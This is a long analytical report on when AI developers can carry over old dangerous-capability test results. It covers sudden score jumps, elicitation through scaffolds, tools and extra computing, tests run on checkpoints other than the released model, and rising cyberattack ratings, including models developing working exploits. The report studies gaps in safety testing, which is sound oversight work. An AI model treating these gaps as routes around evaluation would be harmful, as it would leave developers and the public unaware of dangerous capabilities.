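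Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI models learn unfamiliar games without instructions, climbed in this way in 2026. The test doesn't measure a dangerous ability, but ARC Prize, the organization behind it, scores many models on a standard setup, so the results can be compared over time. When the test came out in March, people could solve all of its games and the best models scored under 1%. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post relaying ARC Prize's early results, gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for the company's next major model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November, a result from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But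 Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The rise from 0.43% to 7.8% doubled the odds 4.3 times, and so did the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%. The first rise was 7 percentage points and the second was 55. Anyone who extrapolated linearly in July, at a little under two points a month, would have expected models to take more than two years to pass 60%, but they took about two months.

The comparison is rough because ARC Prize's score depends on how few moves a model needs as well as on whether it succeeds. The standard setup also held some models back. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. Still, models went from under 1% to 70% on the standard setup in eight months, and a developer that had classified the March score as "far from the threshold" would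 have been wrong well before a yearly review.

### Sudden or smooth gains

A score that stays near zero and then shoots up may come from steady improvement, as in the odds example, or from an ability that arrived all at once. Since 2022, researchers have debated which is more common. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the debate to a paper by Wei and colleagues, who called an ability "emergent" if small models do no better than chance on it but models past a certain size do much better. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps may come from the choice of measure. All-or-nothing scores such as exact match jumped sharply, while the probabilities that a model gives to the right words improved smoothly.

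A model's success rate on a task with several steps can rise quickly even when its success rate per step improves gradually. If a model must get ten steps right in a row and succeeds at each one 80% of the time, it completes the task 11% of the time. Its completion rate rises to 35% at 90% per step and to 60% at 95%, more than five times the original rate.

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, testers can predict a jump in the overall score by scoring the individual steps, which helps them plan tests. The jump can still be dangerous, because an attacker usually needs every step to work. The all-or-nothing score may therefore be closer to the real danger than the smoother per-step score. A developer that saved only the overall score from its last test would have no record of the individual steps.

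The choice of measure doesn't explain every jump in performance. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, lists tasks on which performance jumped even when testers gave partial credit, including modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) and translation between French and English.

More recent work suggests that chance plays a part. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models that differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary starting values of a training run. On some tasks the runs split into two groups, those that had acquired the skill and those that had not. As models got larger, the share of successful runs changed gradually, but any single series of models could show a sudden breakthrough. The pattern held for smooth measures too, so the scoring method could not explain it. *Emergent Capabilities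 Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) discusses the possibility that models learn many separate skills abruptly, and that these small jumps add up to what looks like a smooth overall trend.

Variation between training runs especially weakens carried-over results. Suppose that 20% of training runs at a certain size produce a dangerous skill. A developer that finds no sign of the skill in one model has learned little about the next, which has a 20% chance of having it even if it is the same size. A gain that narrow would probably not show up on general benchmarks.

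A larger *s* in the formula allows for larger jumps. If *s* rises from 0.8 to 1.5, the result in the worked example lasts about five months instead of nine at the slow rate, and a little under four instead of six at the fast rate. Opus 4.6 gives some idea of a realistic jump, since its horizon was about 1.3 doublings above that of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. With *s* at 0.8, a gain that large would happen about one time in seven at the fast rate and one time in 25 at the slow rate. Given how uncertain both horizons are, 0.8 is plausible but could easily be too low.

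However, a bell curve makes very large jumps almost impossible, and raising *s* only partly fixes that. Suppose instead that in any six months there is a 10% chance that a new method adds three doublings on top of the slow trend. The six-month risk in the example then rises from 0.4% to about 9%. Testing more often also helps less. With ordinary variation, a developer at the fast rate could cut its risk from 5% to almost nothing by testing after three months instead of six. With rare large jumps on top of the slow trend, the risk after three months is still about 4%, because a jump could come in the first week. The main protection is to test again whenever the developer adopts a new training method, even if the next scheduled test is months away.

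So far METR's series looks more like uneven growth than rare leaps. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) noted that horizons had grown faster in 2025 than before but without any very large jumps, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are a counterexample, at least on one test. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling the model's performance a "meaningful step change".

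### Skipping several domains at once

A developer that skips five domains, each with a 5% chance of error, has about a 23% chance of being wrong in at least one, if the errors are independent. To keep the overall chance near 5%, it would have to limit the chance of error in each domain to about 1%. In the worked example, that limit shortens the time the developer can rely on a result to about seven months at the slow rate and a little under five at the fast one.

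The errors are unlikely to be independent, because one training run usually improves a model in many fields at once. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which works only to the extent that scores on different tests rise together. If a new model is unexpectedly good at reasoning, it will probably beat expectations in both chemistry and cyberattack.

With a correlation of 0.5 between domains, the chance of at least one error falls from 23% to about 17%. The average number of errors stays the same, so errors tend to occur together. If the developer finds that it was wrong about one skipped domain, the chance that it was also wrong about each of the others rises from 5% to about 24%. Finding an error in one domain is therefore a good reason to test the rest immediately, even those whose results have not reached their expiry dates.

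### When skipping is justified

The formula also gives a rule for deciding whether to skip. At a 5% tolerance, a developer can leave a domain untested if

d > g·t + 1.645·s·√(t/6)

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% of the bell curve beyond it. For a six-month gap with *s* at 0.8, the old model must have been at least 2.2 doublings below the threshold at the slow rate, or 3.0 at the fast rate. In other words, the threshold must be between four and a half and eight times the old model's level.

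The time *t* must cover the whole period from the old test to the next full test, not just the months before the new model's release. If the old result is three months old at release and the next full test is six months away, the developer needs a margin that covers nine months. At the fast rate, that is 4.1 doublings, or a factor of about 17. Counting only the three months before release would give a factor of about 2.6.

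The choice of 5% is arbitrary. It would be better to set the tolerance by comparing the cost of a test with the damage from missing a dangerous ability. If a miss would do 100 times as much damage as the test costs, and testing would prevent that damage, then testing is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 1%. For a harm that could kill thousands of people, the ratio is far higher than 100, so the acceptable risk is far lower. With so few testers available, a developer may still have to skip some domains where the risk exceeds the tolerance. It should then test first where the risk multiplied by the damage is greatest, which may not be where the last model scored highest.

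Skipping is easy to justify when the distance to the threshold is large. A result for a model six doublings away lasts about 14 months at the fast rate and almost two years at the slow one. Skipping can also be justified when progress in the domain is held back by something that better AI doesn't remove, such as the need for enriched uranium to build a nuclear weapon. A quick test every month or two can keep an in-depth test's result valid for longer if it tracks the same ability, since it gives the developer a fresh estimate of *d*.

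The formula's weakest point is its assumption that the developer can measure *d*. Capability thresholds are described in words, and nobody has shown how many doublings of any test score separate a given model from a threshold such as OpenAI's for biological and chemical weapons. A score of zero makes skipping look safest but is even less informative, because a model with no successes has no measured odds to double. Its distance from the threshold could be two doublings or twenty.

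Even in software, where the measurements are best, the gap between tests and real use is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons that Naam derived from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, a difference of more than five doublings. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

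These findings suggest that models may be further from some thresholds than their scores imply. If the 40-hour threshold in the example stood for 40 hours of messy, real-world work, the distance might be eight doublings instead of three, and the old result would stay valid for a year and a half or more. But models can also be closer to a threshold than their scores imply. A beginner in a laboratory may need only short, accurate answers when an experiment goes wrong, and a model can supply those even if it can't work alone for an hour. A developer that can't place a model within a couple of doublings of its threshold can't meaningfully estimate how long the old result will stay valid, so it has to test the model or admit that it is guessing.

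## Gains that need no larger model: reasoning training, tools and more computing per task

Developers train a large AI model in stages. In *pre-training*, traditionally the most expensive stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Its test scores also depend on what developers do afterward, so they can rise sharply while the underlying pre-trained model stays the same. A developer that decides when to retest based on the size of its training runs will miss those gains.

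### How scores rise after pre-training

Reasoning training changes the model itself. The developer gives it problems with checkable answers, such as programming exercises, lets it write out long attempts, and reinforces the attempts that end in a correct answer. Over many rounds, the model gets better at splitting a problem into steps, noticing mistakes and trying another approach. Testers can't get the same effect by giving the older version better prompts, because prompts mostly bring out habits the model already has. Even a careful test of the older version can therefore greatly underestimate a version released after reasoning training.

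Fine-tuning on a specific task also changes the model, but over a narrower range of work. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model that researchers trained further on scientific papers with the mathematical notation left intact. A Minerva model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat a PaLM model with 540 billion on two hard sets of math and science problems. No test of the original model would have predicted that result, and a dangerous-capability evaluation will miss similar gains unless the testers do some fine-tuning themselves.

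With web search, a model can look up facts missing from its training data, and with a code interpreter it can run a calculation instead of guessing the result. A test without tools partly measures what the model has memorized, so it is a poor guide to how the model would do with tools on tasks where it lacked only a recent paper or an exact figure.

AutoGPT, an early scaffold, had GPT-4 write a list of sub-tasks, rank them, save them to memory and carry them out in a loop. LATS, a more elaborate scaffold, searches through possible sequences of actions and learns from the ones that fail. Davidson and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 running in LATS outscored GPT-4 with basic prompting on a set of programming problems, although each problem took roughly 80 times the usual computing. Anyone with access to a model can write a scaffold, so an old result can go out of date even if the developer changes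 nothing.

Testers can also allow more test-time compute, letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts in parallel and submit the best one. To choose among parallel attempts, a computer can run candidate programs to see which ones work. For other questions, the system may take the most common answer or have a second model rate the candidates. In tests of AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind, a small model that generated a million candidate solutions per problem beat a model thirty times its size that generated a thousand. A test that allows only one attempt per problem doesn't measure the gains from making more attempts.

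### Compute-equivalent gain

Because these methods help with different tasks, their benefits are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues converted them into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computing to get the same improvement without the new method. The calculation has three steps:

1. Train a model with an amount of computing *C*, add the new method, and measure the score.
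2. Estimate *C′*, the training computing that a model without the method would need to reach that score.
3. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translation system and a question-answering system. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% as much computing as pre-training. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much computing to train, on tests of factual knowledge, math and questions about dates. On those tests, the gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training computing more than 20-fold. Toolformer improved little on translation, even with a translation system available, so the gain there was equivalent to roughly no extra training computing.

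Most of the methods in the survey had a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark, and many had one above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computing used for the original training. Some methods did not increase the computing needed to run the model, while others increased it more than 100-fold. The largest gain, over 3,900, was for training GPT-3 to follow instructions, but it was based on human ratings of the quality that the training was meant to improve. The same training produced little or no gain on many other language tests.

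Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Researchers who invent a method tend to report the benchmarks where it does best, and some of the comparisons were between models that also differed in other ways. Expressing a gain as an equivalent amount of pre-training also fails when no amount of pre-training would let a bare model do the task, as when a scaffold lets it operate laboratory equipment. This matters for decisions to skip a domain, because an older model may have scored zero for lack of a tool, and testing a larger model without that tool would not have revealed the risk.

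Even with those doubts, the gains are large compared with the margins in the companies' early policies. A 20-fold gain covers more than one and a half of Google DeepMind's planned sixfold intervals, at least in the skill that benefits. In Toolformer's case, it cost a thousandth as much as the original training, which outsiders can often afford. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that even people with few resources could use such enhancements. Davidson and colleagues suggested a safety buffer to cover improvements that nobody had invented when the model was tested.

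### Similar pre-training, very different models

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published better evidence on recent models in the form of their *pretraining loss*. This measures how badly a pre-trained model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later. If two models have the same loss but very different test scores, most of the difference must come from what the developer did after pre-training.

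*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that, after the first reasoning models appeared, the best scores on its own index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. At the slower rate, a 22-point gain would have taken almost four years, but OpenAI released o3 eleven months after GPT-4o. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Three successive versions of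 Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but still scored well below o3. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to set a minimum for its abilities but not a maximum. A developer that reused GPT-4o's results for o3 because the loss had not changed would have badly underestimated o3's abilities.

Pre-training still matters, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, but renewed improvement from GPT-5.3 onward. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pre-training loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured the loss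 on a fixed sample of its own code, which Mowshowitz notes is small. If the acceleration is real, models are now gaining from both pre-training and later stages, and a developer that watched only the later stages would miss the gains from pre-training.

### What this does to triggers stated in computing

Better methods also make training more efficient, so a developer needs less computing to reach a given level of ability. In early 2025 the International AI Safety Report put the improvement at about threefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated about sixfold in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to a single scale, which predicts each score from the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. They acknowledge that a single number can't capture everything a model does, and their method underestimated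 Claude models on coding. The yearly rate is therefore an average that may be wrong for any one risk domain.

If the computing needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold a year, a level that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and under 3 × 10^24 in two. Some laws use a fixed number of operations to decide which models they cover. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned in January 2025 that such laws largely assumed more capable models would come from bigger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning.

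In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays the company's clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post points out that the largest models could still be above 10^26, since Kaplan said only "most". Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). Since June the company has recommended 10^25 instead. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the tenfold reduction offsets about 15 months of progress.

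A company's retest trigger has the same weakness if it counts raw computing. Suppose a developer retests whenever it uses four times as much computing as last time, but keeps its training runs the same size. If better methods raise the effect of a given amount of computing sixfold a year, they alone would produce the equivalent of a fourfold increase in a little over nine months, without ever triggering a retest.

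A trigger stated in effective compute counts better methods, but only to the extent that the tests show their effects. If testers run the old and new models with last year's scaffold and a single attempt, they will miss any ability that depends on newer tools or longer work. Anthropic's former six-month limit partly covered this gap. A developer could also retest whenever it adds a new tool or greatly increases the computing customers can use on each task.

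### How far elicitation moves a score

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured the effect of test-time compute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine, general expert knowledge and cyberattack. Each model could use 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens (the word fragments models read and write) as published tests typically allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the limit rose from about 64,000 tokens to 5 million. The institute also had models summarize their earlier work when it grew too long, and allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt.

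More computing per task raised scores substantially on the cyberattack tasks, Humanity's Last Exam, hard math problems and command-line tasks. Other benchmarks gained less. Repeated submissions helped on all five benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues studied them, while parallel attempts worked best on questions that a model can answer without operating a computer. The team deliberately used simple methods, so a determined attacker might get better results.

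McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally scored higher at large computing budgets, where they solved harder tasks and were more reliable. A comparison at a small budget can therefore make a new model look closer to its predecessor than it is, and developers use such comparisons to decide whether the old result still applies and they can skip a risk domain. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a score for each level of computing and comparing generations over a wide range of budgets.

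Gringras and Salahshoor cite a 2024 METR finding that, on certain agentic tasks, results varied much more with elicitation than with model version. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes two forecasts for each benchmark, one for basic scaffolds and prompts and one for optimized ones. Few system cards report scores for both, so a reader who sees a single low score can't tell which setup produced it.

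### How hard the companies tried

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, reviewed what seven companies had published about elicitation. Anthropic and OpenAI described using tools and repeated attempts in several tests, and both tested model versions without safety training, which do not refuse harmful requests. Neither reported fine-tuning a model for a specific dangerous task. The reviewers found no mention of any of these methods from Google DeepMind or Meta. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI reported no dangerous-capability tests at all. Companies may do more than they publish, so the review may understate their efforts.

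Even the two companies that disclosed the most allowed different numbers of attempts. On hacking exercises, Anthropic counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 30 attempts, while OpenAI allowed 12. A model that succeeds on 3% of attempts would have a 60% chance of passing under Anthropic's rule and a 31% chance under OpenAI's. OpenAI's tests of AI self-improvement often allowed only one attempt, which would give the same model a 3% chance.

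Written policies tend to be vague on how much elicitation effort is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 75% on its explanation of why its elicitation would match that of likely attackers. The developer had listed fine-tuning, groups of cooperating models, better prompts and tools, and had tied its effort to attackers' resources. It lost marks for not saying what those resources were or how much computing it would use for fine-tuning.

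### When the tested version was not the released one

A developer may also test one version of a model and release another. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in December 2024, readers of the o1 system card soon noticed that the model did worse than the earlier o1-preview on several of the company's own tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run its tests for severe risks on an earlier checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, which was worse at following instructions. Roon said the released model was better than the preview "in every meaningful way."

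In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI's card was meant to show whether o1 was safe to release, but reported tests of a weaker model without making that clear. He asked OpenAI which results applied to the final version and had no substantive answer two days later. Roon's defense was that models were improving so fast that the company had to write more of these cards, and that the tests were meant to certify that a model was not dangerous, not to show its best scores. But a low score carried over from a weaker version is poor evidence that the final model is not dangerous, even if the two versions are only weeks apart.

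The test setup was a problem as well as the checkpoint. METR, which tested o1 separately, judged that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, for example because the model misused the tools it was given. METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training, and adjusting the scaffold had already improved the results significantly. Mowshowitz thought o1 might deserve a higher rating in some domains but would have been surprised if it had reached OpenAI's High level, so the episode is stronger evidence that the procedure was weak than that the release was dangerous.

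A second dispute concerned OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use much more computing on each task. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), a post by Parv Mahajan and a co-author, pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro together in March 2026 but published a system card only for Thinking. Mahajan and the co-author could find no safety tests of Pro, which they thought was probably the best system in the world for several kinds of risky work. They had noticed the gap in an earlier version by accident, when they ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking while testing biology skills. The run cost $6,000 and produced markedly better results.

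They corrected the post after readers replied. The practice went back at least to o3-pro, in 2025, and other people had already criticized it. Pro was probably the Thinking model with a scaffold that used extra computing, not a separate model. They still made their main argument, that the best available system could do more in dangerous fields than the model alone, and that OpenAI plainly thought so too, since it charged far more for that system. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards.

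One reply gave what is probably OpenAI's reasoning. If the company has shown that a model is safe even when attackers build their own scaffolds around it, then adding OpenAI's scaffold should create no new danger. This argument holds if the original tests allowed about as much computing as Pro uses. That is doubtful for o3-pro in at least one domain, because OpenAI's published self-improvement tests for o3 often allowed only one attempt.

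OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 states the policy more openly. Because gpt-5-thinking-pro is gpt-5-thinking with parallel test-time compute, OpenAI treated the results for gpt-5-thinking as "strong proxies" and did not repeat most tests. It did measure the pro version on biology, because extra computing could raise some scores there and gpt-5-thinking was already near the High threshold.

The company measures how much extra computing adds only in domains where it already believes the model is close to the alert threshold. This is a sensible use of scarce testing time, but it is circular, because extra computing could itself bring the model close to the threshold in a domain the company skipped. Suppose the threshold is 60 and the ordinary version scores 55 in one domain and 35 in another. If extra computing adds 3 points in the first and 30 in the second, the company tests the first, finds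 a small gain and never learns that the pro version, which uses the extra computing, would score 65 in the second. McFadyen and colleagues found that the benefit of extra computing varied a lot between benchmarks, so a gain on biology questions is a weak guide to the gain on a long hacking task. Running the pro version on a small sample of automated tests in every domain would let the company check for such gains with modest extra testing.

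### Whether strong elicitation overstates the danger

Tests with heavy elicitation can also overestimate what ordinary users get. Most people can't obtain a version without safety training, don't write scaffolds, and won't spend thousands of dollars on one set of questions. On a company's own service, filters may block dangerous requests. A score that took a team of specialists to produce is therefore weak evidence for thresholds defined by what a beginner could do with only the model's help.

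Feedback can also inflate a score. In one version of the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was right, and could keep trying until it succeeded. This setup could be realistic for cyberattacks, since someone breaking into a computer can often see whether each attempt worked. It could be misleading for biology, where someone growing a virus may wait days or weeks for a result and may never learn which step went wrong.

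A developer that overestimates a model's abilities might restrict useful help for biologists or programmers, or occupy specialists with a false alarm. But to decide whether to skip a risk domain, the developer needs to know what the most capable plausible attacker could do. For some threats, that attacker is a well-funded group that can afford the computing. If the developer publishes the model's weights, attackers can also remove its safety training and fine-tune it themselves. McFadyen and colleagues suggest testing at both low and high computing budgets to show what people with few resources and well-resourced groups could each do.

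## Cyberattack: from low ratings to OpenAI's highest in under two years

When OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, it rated the model Medium in three of four risk domains and Low, the bottom of the scale, in the fourth, cyberattack. In September 2026, cyberattack became the first domain in which an OpenAI model reached the top of the scale. OpenAI kept testing the domain in between, so its results show what a developer would have missed by relying on an older score.

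### From Low to "below High"

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a working way of using it. OpenAI's early tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. In December 2024, o1 solved 46% of the high-school-level exercises and 13% of the professional ones, with 12 attempts at each. OpenAI judged this too small an advance in exploiting real-world vulnerabilities for a Medium rating. The older o1-preview had solved slightly more of the professional exercises, 16%, largely because of the difference in following instructions described earlier, so o1's Low rating partly reflected a weakness that had little to do with hacking.

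The rating rose about a month after o3-mini's release. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (February 25, 2025) rated deep research, a system that searches the web over many steps, Medium in all four domains. Deep research could also run code, and it used an early version of o3, so both the model and its tools had changed. At the time, OpenAI could deploy only models that rated Medium or lower after safeguards, so deep research already had the highest rating that allowed release.

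OpenAI then rewrote its framework and dropped the two lower levels, Low and Medium. In April 2025 it reported that o3 and o4-mini, the first models it released under the new version, did not reach High in any domain. Models that would once have been rated Low or Medium were now all "below High", so readers could no longer tell from the label how close o3 was to High.

### Why OpenAI began treating models as High

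A model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI doesn't release a High model until it judges that its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

Scores climbed quickly in the second half of 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, GPT-5 scored 27% on capture-the-flag exercises in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The odds of success had doubled about three times in three months. OpenAI warned that upcoming models might reach High. (The exercises may differ from those that o1 attempted, so its 13% doesn't belong in the same series.)

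In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first model OpenAI treated as High. GPT-5.4 followed in March as the first general-purpose model treated this way, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains why. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do more damage or avoid discovery. It chose a test for each skill and set an alert threshold on each, and GPT-5.4 reached all three. OpenAI wrote that it could not be certain the model had High capability, but could no longer rule it out.

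One of those tests, the Cyber Range, has 15 scenarios set in simulated computer networks, and a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 and GPT-5.4 passed 11. OpenAI lists GPT-5.2 Thinking at 47% (7 of 15), but this counts four scenarios with no reported result as failures. Without those four, its pass rate is 64%, so comparing the headline figures would overstate the progress since GPT-5.2 Thinking.

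OpenAI acknowledged the tests' limits. The simulated networks were tidier than real ones and had no defenders who might notice an intruder and respond. A model needed to do well on all three tests to count as High, so poor results could rule out that rating, but even excellent scores didn't prove that a model could carry out large attacks on well-defended targets. GPT-5.4's High rating was partly a precaution and doesn't show that the model could do everything in the definition.

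Still, models were getting better at cyberattacks. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran GPT-5.4 on 11 long attack scenarios that require planning and recovering from mistakes. The model solved five, compared with one for GPT-5.2, but it was far from reliable, with an average success rate of only 11%. OpenAI later tested GPT-5.6 Sol against the next level, Critical, and kept it at High.

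### Anthropic's path to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic, by contrast, had been assessing cyber operations without a formal capability threshold, and Williams and Freund noted that its February 2026 policy removed the references to cyber operations. Two months later, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Willison recalls in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026) that, when Anthropic announced the restriction, it discussed the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into working exploits. He considers a model that can do this much more dangerous than one that can only find vulnerabilities.

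The episode counts in favor of relying on judgment, since Anthropic acted though no threshold required it to. But the company had not said in advance how much cyber ability would call for restrictions, so outsiders could not check whether it had acted in time. They also had no published estimate of how far its earlier models had been from that point.

### A jump between neighboring models

In May 2026, researchers from several universities published *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which compares Mythos Preview with six other models on 898 tasks. The tasks are built from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, a web browser's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In each task, the model receives a known vulnerability and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to develop a working exploit. The main tests had standard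 software defenses switched off. The researchers then switched the defenses on and repeated the tasks that models had solved.

| Model | Tasks solved, defenses off | Of which Linux kernel | Still solved, defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 12 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
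| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a developer had tested only the four weakest models and set its alert threshold at 90 tasks, or 10%. The best of the four solved 15, so it would have been natural to test the next model lightly. Mythos Preview solved more than ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6 and would have far exceeded the threshold. The developer could not have predicted this from the trend among the Opus models, because the newer Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than Opus 4.6.

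With defenses on, all four weaker models scored zero, so the same developer would have had even less evidence. Mythos Preview solved 45 tasks under those conditions.

Giving the older model more time would not have warned the developer either. Wang and colleagues allowed Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview up to six hours per task. Opus 4.6 solved almost nothing new after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving more tasks well after two hours. A developer that had tried longer runs on Opus 4.6 could have correctly concluded that extra time made little difference to that model, but would have been wrong to assume the same of its successors.

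Opus 4.7's low score is weaker evidence of its ability. It spent an average of 14 minutes per task, and Wang and colleagues found that it often stopped after classifying a vulnerability as unexploitable. Better prompting might have kept it working. Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions, and every model had only one attempt per task. These conditions could have shifted the counts, but they are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

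OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March, solved 54 tasks, and by May its successor, GPT-5.5, had solved 120. The number of Linux kernel tasks solved, which Wang and colleagues regard as an especially important sign of advanced ability, rose from 1 to 22. These figures understate the change, because a success counted only if the model used the vulnerability it was given. Counting every break-in, GPT-5.4 had 65 and GPT-5.5 had 210.

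### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level of cyber capability if it can, without human help, find unknown vulnerabilities of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if it has no plans to release it.

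On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. By September 1 it had gathered more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met the definition of Critical. The company released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

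On several tests, GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new internal test with 22 challenges, of which Sol solved one and Astra solved ten. On Irregular's tests of real software and hardware, Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and Astra solved 86. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of known browser vulnerabilities, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of them from its training data. The company therefore built a set of 20 vulnerabilities disclosed after that data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on this set, and it also found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.

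OpenAI's own experts also had Astra try to break into a widely used browser and an operating system, both with strong defenses. The experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

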